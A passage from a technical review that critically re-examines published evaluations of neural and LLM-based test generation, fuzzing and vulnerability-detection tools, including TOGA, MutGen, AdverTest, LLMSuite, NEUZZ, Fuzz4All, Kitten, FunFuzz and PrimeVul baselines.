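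Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, reran the original experiment and got the same 57 bugs. They traced 38 of them to uncaught exceptions. TOGA's own oracles found the other 19, with 14 found by its assertions and 5 by its predictions that an exception should occur.

Hossain and colleagues also pointed out that JDoctor and the neural assertion writer had used the same prefixes, so in theory both should have found most of those 38 bugs too, unless their own incorrect assertions prevented it. JDoctor, at least, had very few incorrect assertions, with only 2 false alarms in 364 tests. Hossain and colleagues could not check what had gone wrong because the published materials did not explain how the original team had run the other tools.

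The no-exception rule would have found at least 38 bugs on the original prefixes. This gives a rough split of TOGA's lead over Randoop:

57 / 20 = (57 / 38) × (38 / 20), or 2.85 = 1.5 × 1.9

The default behaviour of Java tests thus contributed more to the reported gain than the two neural models did.

Hossain and colleagues then ran TOGA on 223,557 tests for 25 Java systems. It chose the wrong type of oracle 24% of the time and missed 81% of the cases where an exception was the correct outcome. Even when it correctly classified a test as needing an assertion, it wrote none 62% of the time. Of the assertions it did write, 47.5% were wrong. Assertions that compare a result with an exact value had the highest error rate, at 74%, nearly always because TOGA had predicted 0 or 1.

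For a final comparison, they kept only the 34,378 tests for which TOGA had written a correct assertion and ran them on 51,385 mutants. The prefixes alone killed 20,597. EvoSuite's recorded assertions killed another 9,814. TOGA's killed 6,893, but EvoSuite's had missed only 105 of those. The experiment favors EvoSuite because it starts from a program assumed to be correct, where recorded assertions are always right, while TOGA is meant for testing programs that may be wrong.

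In the re-evaluation by Liu and colleagues, TOGA found about 25 bugs that the simple rule missed. They also developed a way to rank the failing tests by how unusual they were. With good ranking, TOGA could be a better use of time than the rule for a programmer who reads only the first few failing tests. These gains are useful but much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

### Test Wars

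By 2025, researchers were asking general-purpose LLMs to write whole tests. Abdullin and colleagues saw problems with the benchmarks used in earlier comparisons. Defects4J and popular GitHub projects were probably in the LLMs' training data, and EvoSuite's developers had spent years improving their tool on SF110. Abdullin and colleagues therefore used GitBug Java, a set of bugs from 2023 that had neither problem. They excluded projects that need a newer version of Java than EvoSuite supports, which left 136 bugs from 24 projects.

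The study compared EvoSuite and TestSpark with Kex, which uses symbolic execution. Kex collects the conditions along a path through the program and asks a constraint solver for inputs that satisfy them. EvoSuite and Kex had 120 seconds per class. TestSpark cannot keep to a time limit, but it took two to three minutes on average. All three tools ran ten times at their default settings, apart from minor changes. TestSpark used GPT-4o because it was the only one of the four LLMs tried that could accept enough text at once for most of the classes.

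| | EvoSuite | Kex | TestSpark with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that compile | 97.3% | 99.99% | 58.0% |
| Mean line coverage | 46.4% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Mean branch coverage | 34.9% | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| Real bugs reproduced | 5.9% | 7.4% | 0% |

EvoSuite had the highest average coverage, but Kex had the highest median branch coverage across classes, at 18.6% compared with 4 to 6% for the others.

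The mutation results are less clear-cut than the abstract's statement that the LLM significantly outperformed the traditional tools. EvoSuite had the highest mean mutation score, 30.6%, while TestSpark had the highest median, 6.3%, and won on the most individual classes. A few high scores can give a tool the highest mean even if it loses on most classes. For example, if one tool scores 90, 0 and 0 on three classes and another scores 20, 5 and 5, the first has a mean of 30 against 10, but the second has the higher median and wins two of the three classes. Because the best median was only 6.3%, many of TestSpark's wins could be one very low score beating another.

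There is still some reason to think that GPT-4o wrote better oracles. The researchers read a sample of the tests and found that GPT-4o wrote more and better assertions in many cases. They also found classes where all of its tests compiled and its coverage equalled or beat that of the other tools. A newer LLM that made fewer compilation errors would probably do better than GPT-4o.

Despite its better assertions, TestSpark reproduced none of the real bugs. The traditional tools reproduced few, and their scores may overstate how well they detect bugs. The researchers generated tests from the faulty program, ran them on both the faulty and repaired versions, and counted any difference in the results as a success. An EvoSuite test that recorded the faulty behaviour and then failed on the repaired program would therefore count, although it would never have alerted anyone to the bug.

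### Three tools that report beating EvoSuite

Wang and colleagues call their tool MutGen. Two more recent tools are AdverTest, from *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), and LLMSuite, from *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman, 2026). All three papers compare their tool with EvoSuite, but under quite different conditions. The table lists each new tool's score before EvoSuite's.

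| | MutGen | AdverTest | LLMSuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on EvoSuite? | No | No | Yes |
| EvoSuite's time limit | 150 seconds | 500 seconds | 900 seconds |
| EvoSuite's settings | Default, plus a version aimed at mutants | Only the time limit specified | Default, apart from the longer limit |
| Test material | 204 single-method problems | 200 bugs from Defects4J | 100 classes from language-processing libraries |
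| Branch coverage | 95.8% v 93.4%; 94.8% v 98.9% | 57.1% v 61.5% | 68.6% v 53.3% |
| Mutation score | 89.5% v 69.5%; 89.1% v 58.9% | None given for EvoSuite | 63% v 58% |
| Real bugs detected | Not tested | 66.6% v 44.4% | Not tested |

MutGen has two sets of scores because Wang and colleagues used two benchmarks, one of short programming exercises (HumanEval-Java) and one of harder puzzles from the website LeetCode. The LLMSuite scores are medians and the others are averages.

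**MutGen** gives an LLM (Llama 3.3) a list of mutants that the tests have not killed and asks for tests that would kill them. Its mutation score was 20 points higher than EvoSuite's on the exercises and 30 points higher on the puzzles, with no significant difference in coverage. The time limits were fair, since MutGen took 126 to 149 seconds on average. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of EvoSuite that tries to kill mutants instead of covering branches. It did slightly worse than the default version, and they suspect its methods for creating mutants, which nobody has updated for about ten years, are too limited.

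MutGen's prompt included a list of mutants from PITest, the same program that calculated the final scores. Neither version of EvoSuite had this advantage. But it can't explain the whole gap, because a plain prompt with no list of mutants also beat EvoSuite on both benchmarks.

The selection of problems also widened the gap. HumanEval-Java has 160 problems, and Wang and colleagues discarded the 56 on which both tools had killed every mutant, because they did not distinguish the tools. If those problems are included with scores of 100%, MutGen's average rises to about 93% and EvoSuite's to about 80%, which reduces MutGen's lead from 20 points to 13.

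The LLM's remaining lead looks real for small, self-contained functions. It may not hold for ordinary projects, where a test often has to build several connected objects before it can call the code being tested. Wang and colleagues leave such projects for later work. Their problems are also well known, with solutions widely available online, so contamination may have helped the LLM, although its training data is unlikely to have included these particular mutants.

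**AdverTest** alternates between two LLM agents, one that writes tests and another that writes mutants the tests fail to kill. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it detected 66.6% of the Defects4J bugs, compared with 44.4% for EvoSuite, even though EvoSuite covered more of the code. The paper reports the difference in detection as a 50% improvement.

AdverTest may have had more time than EvoSuite, although the reported times look similar. Chang and colleagues gave EvoSuite 500 seconds per bug, while AdverTest averaged 485 seconds per method. The Defects4J sample has about 3.2 methods per bug, so AdverTest would have used about 1,550 seconds per bug, three times EvoSuite's allowance. However, the paper also lists the 500 seconds among its per-method times, so EvoSuite may have had that long for each method. AdverTest also had the advantage of working only on the methods that the repair changed, whereas EvoSuite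 normally spreads its effort over a whole class.

Defects4J has been public for over a decade, so its bugs may be in the LLM's training data. To reduce this risk, Chang and colleagues included another 47 bugs from projects that were added to a different collection, GrowingBugs, after the training data ended. AdverTest detected 31 of these and EvoSuite 19, a gap similar to the one on Defects4J. Some of these bugs are older than the collection, so they could still be in the training data.

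AdverTest is probably better than EvoSuite at this task, since leads of 22 points on one benchmark and 26 on another are unlikely to be due to chance. How much better is uncertain until someone runs EvoSuite on the same methods for the same amount of time. The paper reports no mutation score for EvoSuite, so this margin cannot be compared with MutGen's.

**LLMSuite**, by Deljouyi and colleagues, adds an LLM to EvoSuite. When 20 generations pass without progress on any branch, LLMSuite prompts GPT-4o for new tests, translates them into EvoSuite's internal format and adds them to the population. The search can then alter and combine them like any others. For example, one class in the study handles verbs such as "give up" and needs them in the form "gave_up" with a grammatical label attached. EvoSuite is very unlikely to assemble that input by chance, but an LLM can write it immediately.

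LLMSuite adds an LLM to EvoSuite, the best traditional tool, so comparing the two shows what the LLM contributes. Both had 900 seconds per class, up from EvoSuite's default of 60, and five runs each. LLMSuite's median branch coverage was 15 percentage points higher. It was clearly better than EvoSuite on 36 classes and clearly worse on 2, with no clear difference on the other 62. Tests written by GPT-4o alone had a median branch coverage of 33%, far below EvoSuite's.

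The gain in mutation score was much smaller, at 5 points. Deljouyi and colleagues report an effect size, the probability that LLMSuite beats the other tool, of 0.57 for mutation score and 0.72 for branch coverage, where 0.5 means no difference. They attribute the difference between the two measures to the oracles, because LLMSuite uses the LLM's inputs but EvoSuite still writes the assertions.

Of the three results, LLMSuite's coverage gain looks the most reliable. The baseline, EvoSuite, ran with a generous time limit and its best search algorithm, DynaMOSA, and the researchers reported a modest result on mutation score alongside the better one on coverage. But they chose language-processing libraries because EvoSuite performs poorly on them, and even there the gain was uneven. Median branch coverage rose from 30% to 49% in CoreNLP, which supplied 42 of the 100 classes, but only from 78%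 to 79% in another library, Mallet. An LLM might therefore add little to the search on ordinary Java code.

The results also depended on the LLM. A version with the smaller CodeLlama, which received one method at a time instead of a whole class, averaged 8.6 points less branch coverage than plain EvoSuite. CodeLlama was slow to respond, and the researchers suspect that waiting for it left less time for the search.

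### What the choice of metric changes

On coverage, EvoSuite does as well as MutGen and better than AdverTest or TestSpark. On mutation score, it does clearly worse than MutGen, and whether it beats TestSpark depends on the kind of average used. A plausible explanation is that EvoSuite is better at reaching code and LLMs are better at checking what the code does. LLMSuite fits this explanation, since it kept EvoSuite's assertions and gained little on mutation score.

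For most users, mutation score is the more informative of the two, but it is also biased. Researchers create mutants from a program they assume is correct, so a tool can get every oracle right by copying the program's current output. Both MutGen and EvoSuite do this. When one of MutGen's assertions fails, MutGen prompts the LLM to replace the expected value with the one the code returned. A high mutation score therefore shows that the tests would catch future mistakes, but not that they would find existing bugs.

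Counting real bugs doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Chang and colleagues generated all their tests from the repaired programs and used the faulty ones only for scoring. They argue that this is fair because every tool gets the same program, and that a tool working from the faulty version would record the faulty behaviour as correct. This is reasonable for comparing regression tests, but it means AdverTest's 66.6% is the share of bugs its tests would catch if the bugs were reintroduced.

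Using the repaired program may also help AdverTest more than EvoSuite. In one case, a program for drawing charts crashed when a block was wider than its container. The repair used a function that picks the larger of two numbers. AdverTest's mutant-writing agent swapped this for the function that picks the smaller, which more or less recreated the original bug, and the other agent then wrote a test to catch it. The faulty program would not have had this line to change. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect it to affect only a minority of bugs.

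MutGen and AdverTest offer some encouraging evidence that LLM-generated tests can protect a program against future mistakes. For finding bugs already in a program, the most realistic test among these studies is the re-evaluation of TOGA, in which a rule that used no model found more than two-thirds as many bugs as TOGA did. TOGA's CodeBERT is tiny by current standards, and a modern LLM may well do better, but MutGen, AdverTest and LLMSuite have not been evaluated this way.

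## A neural fuzzer, its re-test and the rebuttal

Hossain and colleagues could criticise TOGA with some confidence because they had first reproduced the 57 bugs it had found. The re-test of NEUZZ, a tool that uses a neural network to search for crashes, was disputed. One team reported in 2023 that NEUZZ's gains did not hold up, and NEUZZ's developers replied in 2024 that errors in the team's set-up had caused the poor results. NEUZZ applies machine learning to code, but it is not an LLM. It trains a small network from scratch for each program it tests, and the network learns nothing about programming in general.

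### How fuzzers search for crashes

A fuzzer runs a program on many odd or damaged inputs and detects crashes or hangs, which may point to a security flaw. It doesn't need the expected output for each input, because a crash is almost always wrong.

Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) also record which parts of the program each input reaches. AFL starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, such as small images for an image viewer. It changes them at random, keeps any changed input that reaches a new edge (a jump from one block of code to another), and then changes those inputs in turn. This resembles EvoSuite's search, except that AFL does not favor inputs that come close to taking a branch.

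*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes fuzzing as an optimisation problem. Ideally, a fuzzer would maximise a function F(x) that equals 1 if input x triggers a bug and 0 otherwise. But F is 0 almost everywhere, so it gives the fuzzer no guidance. Coverage-guided fuzzers instead maximise F′(x), the number of new edges that x reaches. F′ is easier to maximise because many more inputs score above zero, but it still changes in sudden jumps.

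Their example is a program that reads two numbers, a and b, and calculates 3 to the power of a + b. A bug appears only when the result is between 1 and 2, which means a + b is between 0 and about 0.63. Because AFL changes the numbers at random, it may take a long time to hit this range even if it already has inputs on both sides of it.

NEUZZ trains its network on inputs that a fuzzer such as AFL has already produced, along with the edges each one reached. The network predicts from an input's bytes which edges the program will follow. Its predictions change smoothly as the bytes change, so NEUZZ can calculate a gradient, which shows how strongly each byte affects the prediction for a given edge. NEUZZ then changes the bytes with the most influence. In an image file, for example, these might be the bytes that give the width. It runs the new inputs on the real program and periodically retrains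 the network on the results.

Dongdong She and colleagues compared the neural fuzzer NEUZZ with 10 other fuzzers on 10 real programs. They reported that in 24-hour runs, NEUZZ achieved three times more edge coverage than the other fuzzers and found 31 previously unknown bugs that the others had missed.

### The 2023 re-test

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested NEUZZ and related neural fuzzers on 23 programs. They ran each fuzzer 30 times on each program, for 24 hours each time, which is 690 days of computing per fuzzer. The whole evaluation took more than 11 years of CPU time and 5.5 years of GPU time.

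The baselines were AFL and two newer fuzzers, AFL++ and HavocMAB. AFL++ is an improved version of AFL that many researchers now use as the standard comparison, and HavocMAB learns during a run which of AFL's random changes work best. Nicolae and colleagues found that the original claims for neural fuzzers did not hold and that the traditional fuzzers almost always did better. They also wrote their own version of NEUZZ, called Neuzz++, which fixed some practical problems and improved on the original but did not change the overall result.

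They blamed the idea, the code and the original experiments. A network can learn how to reach an edge only if some existing input has reached it, but a fuzzer mostly looks for edges that no input has reached. Rare edges are also hard to learn, because the network can be right almost every time by predicting "not reached". The code relied on outdated components and fixed constants, which made it hard to run on new programs.

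### The developers' reply

She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, called the re-test's main conclusion "entirely wrong" and listed four errors:

- an initialisation bug in persistent mode, in which a fuzzer runs many inputs in one process instead of restarting the program each time
- a program crash
- an error in collecting the network's training data
- a mistake in collecting the fuzzing results

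They also complained that the re-test had trained the network on noisy data without cleaning it properly. After correcting these problems, She and colleagues reported that NEUZZ consistently beat AFL in new tests on four programs, with five runs each. Nicolae and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

If the errors are as described, the re-test's scores for NEUZZ are unreliable against every baseline, including AFL++. Its thirty runs don't help, because a bug in the set-up affects them all in the same way. The reply's five runs can be enough to establish a clear lead. If two fuzzers were equally good, all five runs of the first would beat all five of the second only 1 time in 252. The reply's bigger weakness is its small number of programs, since a lead on four may not extend to the other 19.

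Beating AFL also doesn't show that NEUZZ beats newer fuzzers such as AFL++, because both could be better than AFL with either one ahead of the other. The original NEUZZ paper couldn't have compared against AFL++, which came out later. But by 2024, anyone choosing a fuzzer would have wanted to know whether NEUZZ beat AFL++, and the reply doesn't include that comparison.

The reply does not address Neuzz++ either, so the finding that traditional fuzzers beat it still stands. However, some of the alleged errors, such as the one in collecting results, could have affected Neuzz++ too.

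So NEUZZ probably beats AFL on some programs, but there is no good evidence that it beats AFL++. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 survey, still credits NEUZZ with substantial improvements over AFL.

### Re-tests can handicap the new method

A team that re-tests someone else's tool has much the same problem as a team running an old baseline. It knows the tool less well than the developers do and has less reason to investigate a disappointing score. In both cases, a bug that lowers the score makes the team's own paper look better, whether that paper introduces a new tool or criticizes an existing one.

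The complaint about noisy data is harder to judge than the four alleged bugs. A crash in the test set-up is clearly a fault, but people can reasonably disagree about how much data cleaning a re-test should include. Each method in a comparison should get similar effort, but if NEUZZ needs careful data preparation to work, its users will have to do it too.

The best safeguard is to reproduce the original result before changing anything, as Hossain and colleagues did with TOGA. When a re-test fails to reproduce it, the original claim may be wrong or the re-test may have a bug, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. Sending the set-up to the original developers before publication would catch some of these bugs with little effort.

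### LLMs and AFL++

Speed is a serious problem for LLM-based fuzzers. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* that AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs per second, so it could try 30,000 inputs while an LLM takes ten seconds to suggest one change. They therefore let AFL++ keep making its ordinary changes while it waited for the LLM. They tried four open LLMs on FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and none consistently beat plain AFL++.

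An LLM can avoid most of this delay by writing a program that generates inputs, instead of writing each input. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) does this with a tool called G2FUZZ, which adds the generated files to AFL++'s search. G2FUZZ did best on five of 11 FuzzBench programs and AFL++ on two, and AFL++ had the second-best average rank. The paper also compares G2FUZZ with AFL++ in several configurations, which makes the baseline harder to beat than default settings alone would.

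*SDLLMFuzz* (2026) also reports finding more bugs than AFL++ in 24 hours, with the same hardware and time limits for every method. The full tool also found more bugs than a version of AFL++ that starts from LLM-written seeds, so the rest of the tool contributes something beyond the seeds.

### Compilers and a stronger baseline

LLMs are a natural fit for testing compilers because a compiler's inputs are programs. *Fuzz4All* (2023) introduced an LLM-based fuzzer that reads a language's documentation and writes test programs. The fuzzer achieved higher coverage than its C and C++ baselines, which were traditional tools on default settings, including Csmith, a well-known generator of random C programs.

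*Kitten* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that Csmith was a poor match for Fuzz4All. Csmith writes only well-defined programs because its purpose is to catch compilers that translate correct code incorrectly. Fuzz4All looks for crashes and hangs, which broken programs can cause just as well as correct ones. The paper proposes a different baseline, also called Kitten, which uses no machine learning. It takes programs from a compiler's own test suite and swaps, deletes or repeats pieces of them.

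In 24-hour runs, Kitten covered 48% more of GCC, a widely used C compiler, than Fuzz4All did, and 10% more of LLVM, GCC's main rival. It found an average of 19.3 bugs per run in GCC, compared with 5.7 for Fuzz4All, and 20.3 in LLVM, compared with 0.3. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Compiler Testing*, Tian and colleagues reported that an earlier version of Kitten found 34 distinct crashes and 1,750 hangs, while an older generation of neural program generators found 1 crash and 3 hangs.

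Csmith can still be a strong baseline for other kinds of bug. In *On the Practicality of LLM-Based Compiler Fuzzing*, Ricardo, Santos Junior and colleagues looked for cases where a compiler produces a larger file than it should. In three hours, Csmith generated 2,063 programs on an ordinary laptop processor and found 96 such cases. The best LLM, a small version of Llama 3.1 running on a powerful A100 GPU, generated 186 programs and found about five. Success rates per compiled program were almost the same, 4.7% for Csmith and 4.9% for the LLM, so nearly all of Csmith's advantage came from speed. Ricardo and colleagues point out that the LLM method is much easier to adapt to other programming languages.

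### FunFuzz and Kitten over 24 hours

*FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. Its tool uses an LLM to write C programs and keeps those that make the compiler run new lines of its own code. Five groups of programs evolve separately and exchange some of their best members every three hours. The study ran FunFuzz, Fuzz4All and Kitten three times each, for 24 hours per run. It also tested a version of FunFuzz that starts from Kitten's seeds.

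| | Fuzz4All | Kitten | FunFuzz | FunFuzz with Kitten's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines covered, GCC | 292,872 | 316,900 | 329,905 | 372,275 |
| Lines covered, Clang | 597,822 | 620,312 | 634,091 | 653,402 |
| Distinct bugs, GCC | 5 | 9 | 14 | 34 |
| Distinct bugs, Clang | 14 | 26 | 24 | 52 |

Clang is the C compiler built on LLVM. The coverage figures are averages, and the bug counts combine the three runs.

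Here Kitten leads Fuzz4All by 8% on GCC and 4% on LLVM, compared with 48% and 10% in Kitten's own paper. Fuzz4All found 14 bugs in Clang, after finding only one in LLVM across all three earlier runs. The compilers were newer this time, which may account for some of the change. But Xie and colleagues had used Fuzz4All's default configuration, while Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave it the same LLM as FunFuzz and automatically tidied its output before compiling it. Kitten's original lead may have been partly due to a weak set-up for the LLM.

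The choice of baseline also changes FunFuzz's gain. Its coverage of GCC is 13% higher than Fuzz4All's but only 4% higher than Kitten's:

329,905 / 292,872 = (329,905 / 316,900) × (316,900 / 292,872), or 1.13 ≈ 1.04 × 1.08

On Clang the gain falls from 6% to 2%. FunFuzz achieved these small leads with fewer than a third as many programs as Kitten. It found more bugs on GCC (14 to 9) but fewer on Clang (24 to 26), and differences this small could easily be luck. The paper's conclusion that FunFuzz found more bugs than the non-LLM baseline is therefore too strong for C.

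Kitten may have performed below its best on GCC because its seeds came from LLVM's test suites, whereas Xie and colleagues had used each compiler's own. The two fuzzers were given equal time on the same machine, but FunFuzz also had an A100 GPU for its LLM.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues treat the version with Kitten's seeds as an upper bound rather than a direct comparison, because the ordinary FunFuzz and Fuzz4All start without those seeds. But it is the closest match to Kitten for judging what the LLM adds to a traditional fuzzer, since both start with the same programs. It covered 17% more of GCC and 5% more of Clang than Kitten, and found 34 bugs to Kitten's 9 and 52 to Kitten's 26. Those margins are probably too large to be due to chance. The extra hardware could still explain some of the difference, but Kitten's coverage was already levelling off before the 24 hours ended, so a faster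 machine might not have helped it much.

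## Vulnerability detection compared with simple code metrics

Many researchers have trained language models to find security flaws by examining code without running it. The usual task is to decide whether a single function, often in C or C++, contains a vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% framed the problem this way.

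A program can count the loops, variables and pointers in a single function almost instantly, and a small classifier can learn which counts tend to go with vulnerable code. On PrimeVul, a benchmark with unusually careful labels, such a classifier did as well as the best fine-tuned language models.

### PrimeVul

Most benchmarks for this task come from security fixes. Researchers label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable and the new version as safe, but a fix often changes functions that were never vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, cite an estimate that only 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular data set, are actually vulnerable. They also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had exact copies in its training set.

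Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid both problems. It includes a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if the public record of the vulnerability points to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The data set has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects. They sorted the functions by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. A model therefore learns from older code and judges newer code, as it would in practice.

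Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in PrimeVul's test set, or 2.7%, are vulnerable. A rule that labels every function safe would be 97.3% accurate, higher than any of the five models that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, but its F1 would be 0%. A rule that labels every function vulnerable would have an F1 of about 5%.

StarCoder 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul but only 3% on PrimeVul. This comparison exaggerates the drop because the model had learned from BigVul's faulty labels. After training on PrimeVul, it reached 18%. UniXcoder, with only 125 million parameters, had the best result at 21%. When Ding and colleagues limited false alarms to 0.5% of benign functions, UniXcoder missed 89% of the vulnerable ones. On this test set, that means it found about 75 vulnerable functions and raised up to 126 false alarms.

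### Twenty-three numbers per function

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared language models with code metrics, which are simple measurements of a program that date back to the 1970s. They chose 23 that depend only on a function's syntax:

| Group | Metrics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells (signs of poor design) | 5 | "Goto" statements, unexplained numbers, ignored return values |
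| Complexity | 12 | Local variables, loops, parameters, depth of nesting |
| Memory | 3 | Memory allocations, uses of pointers |
| Syntax tree | 3 | Number of nodes, height of the tree |

A syntax tree is a diagram of how the parts of a function fit together. To calculate a metric, a program selects certain parts of the tree, gives each a value and combines the values. To count "goto" statements, it gives each one a value of 1 and adds them up. To find the depth of the deepest loop, it takes the depth of every loop and keeps the largest. None of the metrics depends on variable names or the function's purpose.

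Weissberg and colleagues used Auto-ML software to search for a good classifier based on the 23 numbers. The software tried fifteen traditional types of model, such as random forests and support vector machines, adjusted their settings and combined the best. They limited the search to ten minutes and four processor cores. The resulting classifier has about 7 million parameters, 6% as many as UniXcoder.

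They fine-tuned five language models on the same labelled functions. They also prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to reason step by step about a sample of 2,000 test functions, without training them on PrimeVul. For comparison, they included two static analysers and two graph neural networks, which learn from diagrams of how code and data flow through a function. They ran the language models and the metrics classifier ten times each.

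| Method | Parameters | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69 ± 1.43 |
| **Code metrics** | 7 million | 20.32 ± 0.59 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50 ± 1.17 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.57 ± 0.54 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48 ± 1.23 |
| Better graph neural network | Not given | 17.8 ± 3.85 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.09 ± 0.41 |
| Better static analyser | None | 14.2 |
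| GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 10 billion | 5.80 ± 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | About 1 trillion | 5.31 ± 0.35 |
| Random guessing | None | 4.42 ± 0.19 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and the sizes of the GPT models are estimates. UniXcoder scores 0.37 points higher than the code metrics, a difference well within the uncertainty.

The number of local variables was the best single metric. A classifier using only this metric achieved over 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 metrics, which puts it above StarCoder 2. Seven other metrics each gave more than 75% on their own, and removing any one metric from the full set made little difference. Many of them probably measure much the same thing, the size of the function, and a longer function has more places for a mistake.

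The language models seem to have been set up adequately, since UniXcoder's 20.7% is close to the 21.4% that Ding and colleagues had reported. But the metrics were tuned more, with an automatic search over models and settings, while the language models had a standard training run. Ding and colleagues got UniXcoder up to 24.5% by penalising it more heavily for missing a vulnerable function, which would put it four points ahead of the metrics. However, this mostly seems to have made the model flag more functions. With false alarms held at 0.5%, it still missed around 90% of the vulnerable ones.

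Weissberg and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold a model uses to flag functions. Code metrics scored 13.8%, PDBERT 13.4% and UniXcoder 13.3%, so the tie is not just due to the choice of thresholds.

### Are the language models counting too?

Weissberg and colleagues suspected that the language models relied on much the same information as the metrics. Two methods can get the same score for different reasons, so the researchers ran four tests on the five fine-tuned models to check.

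They first checked whether the models had access to the metrics. Before a model decides whether a function is vulnerable, it turns the function into a list of numbers called an embedding. If a linear formula can recover a metric from the embedding, the model has access to that metric. The formula explained 91% of the variation in the number of syntax tree nodes with UniXcoder and 80% with CodeGen 2.5.

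Next, they added the 23 metrics to each model's embedding and retrained the classifier. The average F1 changed by less than 0.14 points. This shows that the metrics add almost nothing to the language models, which is unsurprising if the embeddings already contain them. The evidence that the language models add nothing to the metrics comes from the tie between the two when tested separately, not from this experiment.

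They then found that the models tended to flag functions with high values on most metrics. But two methods trained to predict the same labels will usually agree to some extent, even if they work differently.

Weissberg and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions depend causally on the metrics. If a model relies on the metrics, changing them should change its predictions. To avoid the strange code that artificial edits might produce, they compared each function with its previous and next versions in the project's history. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the change in a model's prediction from the changes in the metrics. The formula's R², the share of the variation in prediction changes that it explains, was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT, 0.25 for LineVul and close to 0 for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

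"Causal" is a strong word for this because real edits change many things at once. For example, adding a missing check on the length of an input removes a flaw, but it also adds a branch, which changes several metrics. A model that correctly identified the effect of the check would change its prediction, and the metrics would appear to explain the change. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that hidden variables of this kind could make the dependence look stronger or weaker than it is.

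The larger models' results are harder to interpret. These models may analyse the code in more depth or use other simple features that the 23 metrics don't cover. Weissberg and colleagues favour the second explanation, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores. Their inference is reasonable but indirect, and they did not run these tests on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

### How much a tie at 20% can show

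All of these methods did badly. Weissberg and colleagues recommend code metrics only as a check that a more complicated model has learned more than the metrics capture, not as a way to find vulnerabilities. Their result is strong evidence that earlier papers on fine-tuned models left out a baseline that would have matched those models. It is weaker evidence about what language models can do, because the benchmark may contain little information they can use.

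Risse and colleagues describe a function that divides by a number supplied by its caller. If that number is zero, the program crashes. The function is vulnerable unless every caller rules out zero, but the benchmark doesn't include the callers. They concluded that more than 90% of the functions they examined in the most popular data sets could not be classified as vulnerable or safe without such context. These include many functions labelled safe that would be vulnerable if called in an unsafe way.

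A standard classifier trained only on word counts, ignoring word order, also scored about as well as state-of-the-art models. If a function's vulnerability usually depends on context outside the function, a model shown only the function can use only rough clues such as length and vocabulary, and reasoning well about code would do little to raise its score.

GPT-4o's poor score needs separate treatment because GPT-4o had only a prompt, while UniXcoder and the metrics classifier had learned from PrimeVul's training set, including how rare vulnerable functions are. The estimate is also rough, since GPT-4o's sample of 2,000 functions would have contained about 50 vulnerable ones. An earlier result suggests that prompted models flagged code too readily. When Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, GPT-4 called both versions vulnerable in 54%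 of the pairs and got both right in only 13%.

### Newer models on single functions

Newer models appear to score much higher. *TREAT* (2025) reports an F1 of 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.2% for GPT-5 on PrimeVul functions, but these scores seem to come from roughly balanced selections, where vulnerable functions are far more common than in the full test set. This difference can greatly change a model's score. UniXcoder has an F1 of 77% on PrimeVul data in *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025), compared with 21% in the original PrimeVul paper. The best fine-tuned version of Llama, a much larger model, only matched UniXcoder's 77%.

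*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how some 2026 models would do on the full test set. It uses 526 PrimeVul functions, 266 of them vulnerable, from the ten most common categories of flaw. On this set, flagging every function as vulnerable gives an F1 of 67%, which is higher than the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

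Recall and the false positive rate (the share of benign functions flagged) do not depend on how common vulnerable functions are, but precision does. If *p* is the share of vulnerable functions, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

GPT-5.4 had a recall of 45.5% and a false positive rate of 8.5%. If 2.7% of 10,000 functions were vulnerable, the usual share in PrimeVul, it would find 123 of the 270 vulnerable functions and raise about 827 false alarms, giving a precision of 13% and an F1 of about 20%.

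| | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | F1 on the balanced set (%) | Estimated F1 at 2.7% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLens | 82.3 | 31.5 | 77.2 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.1 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 12 |
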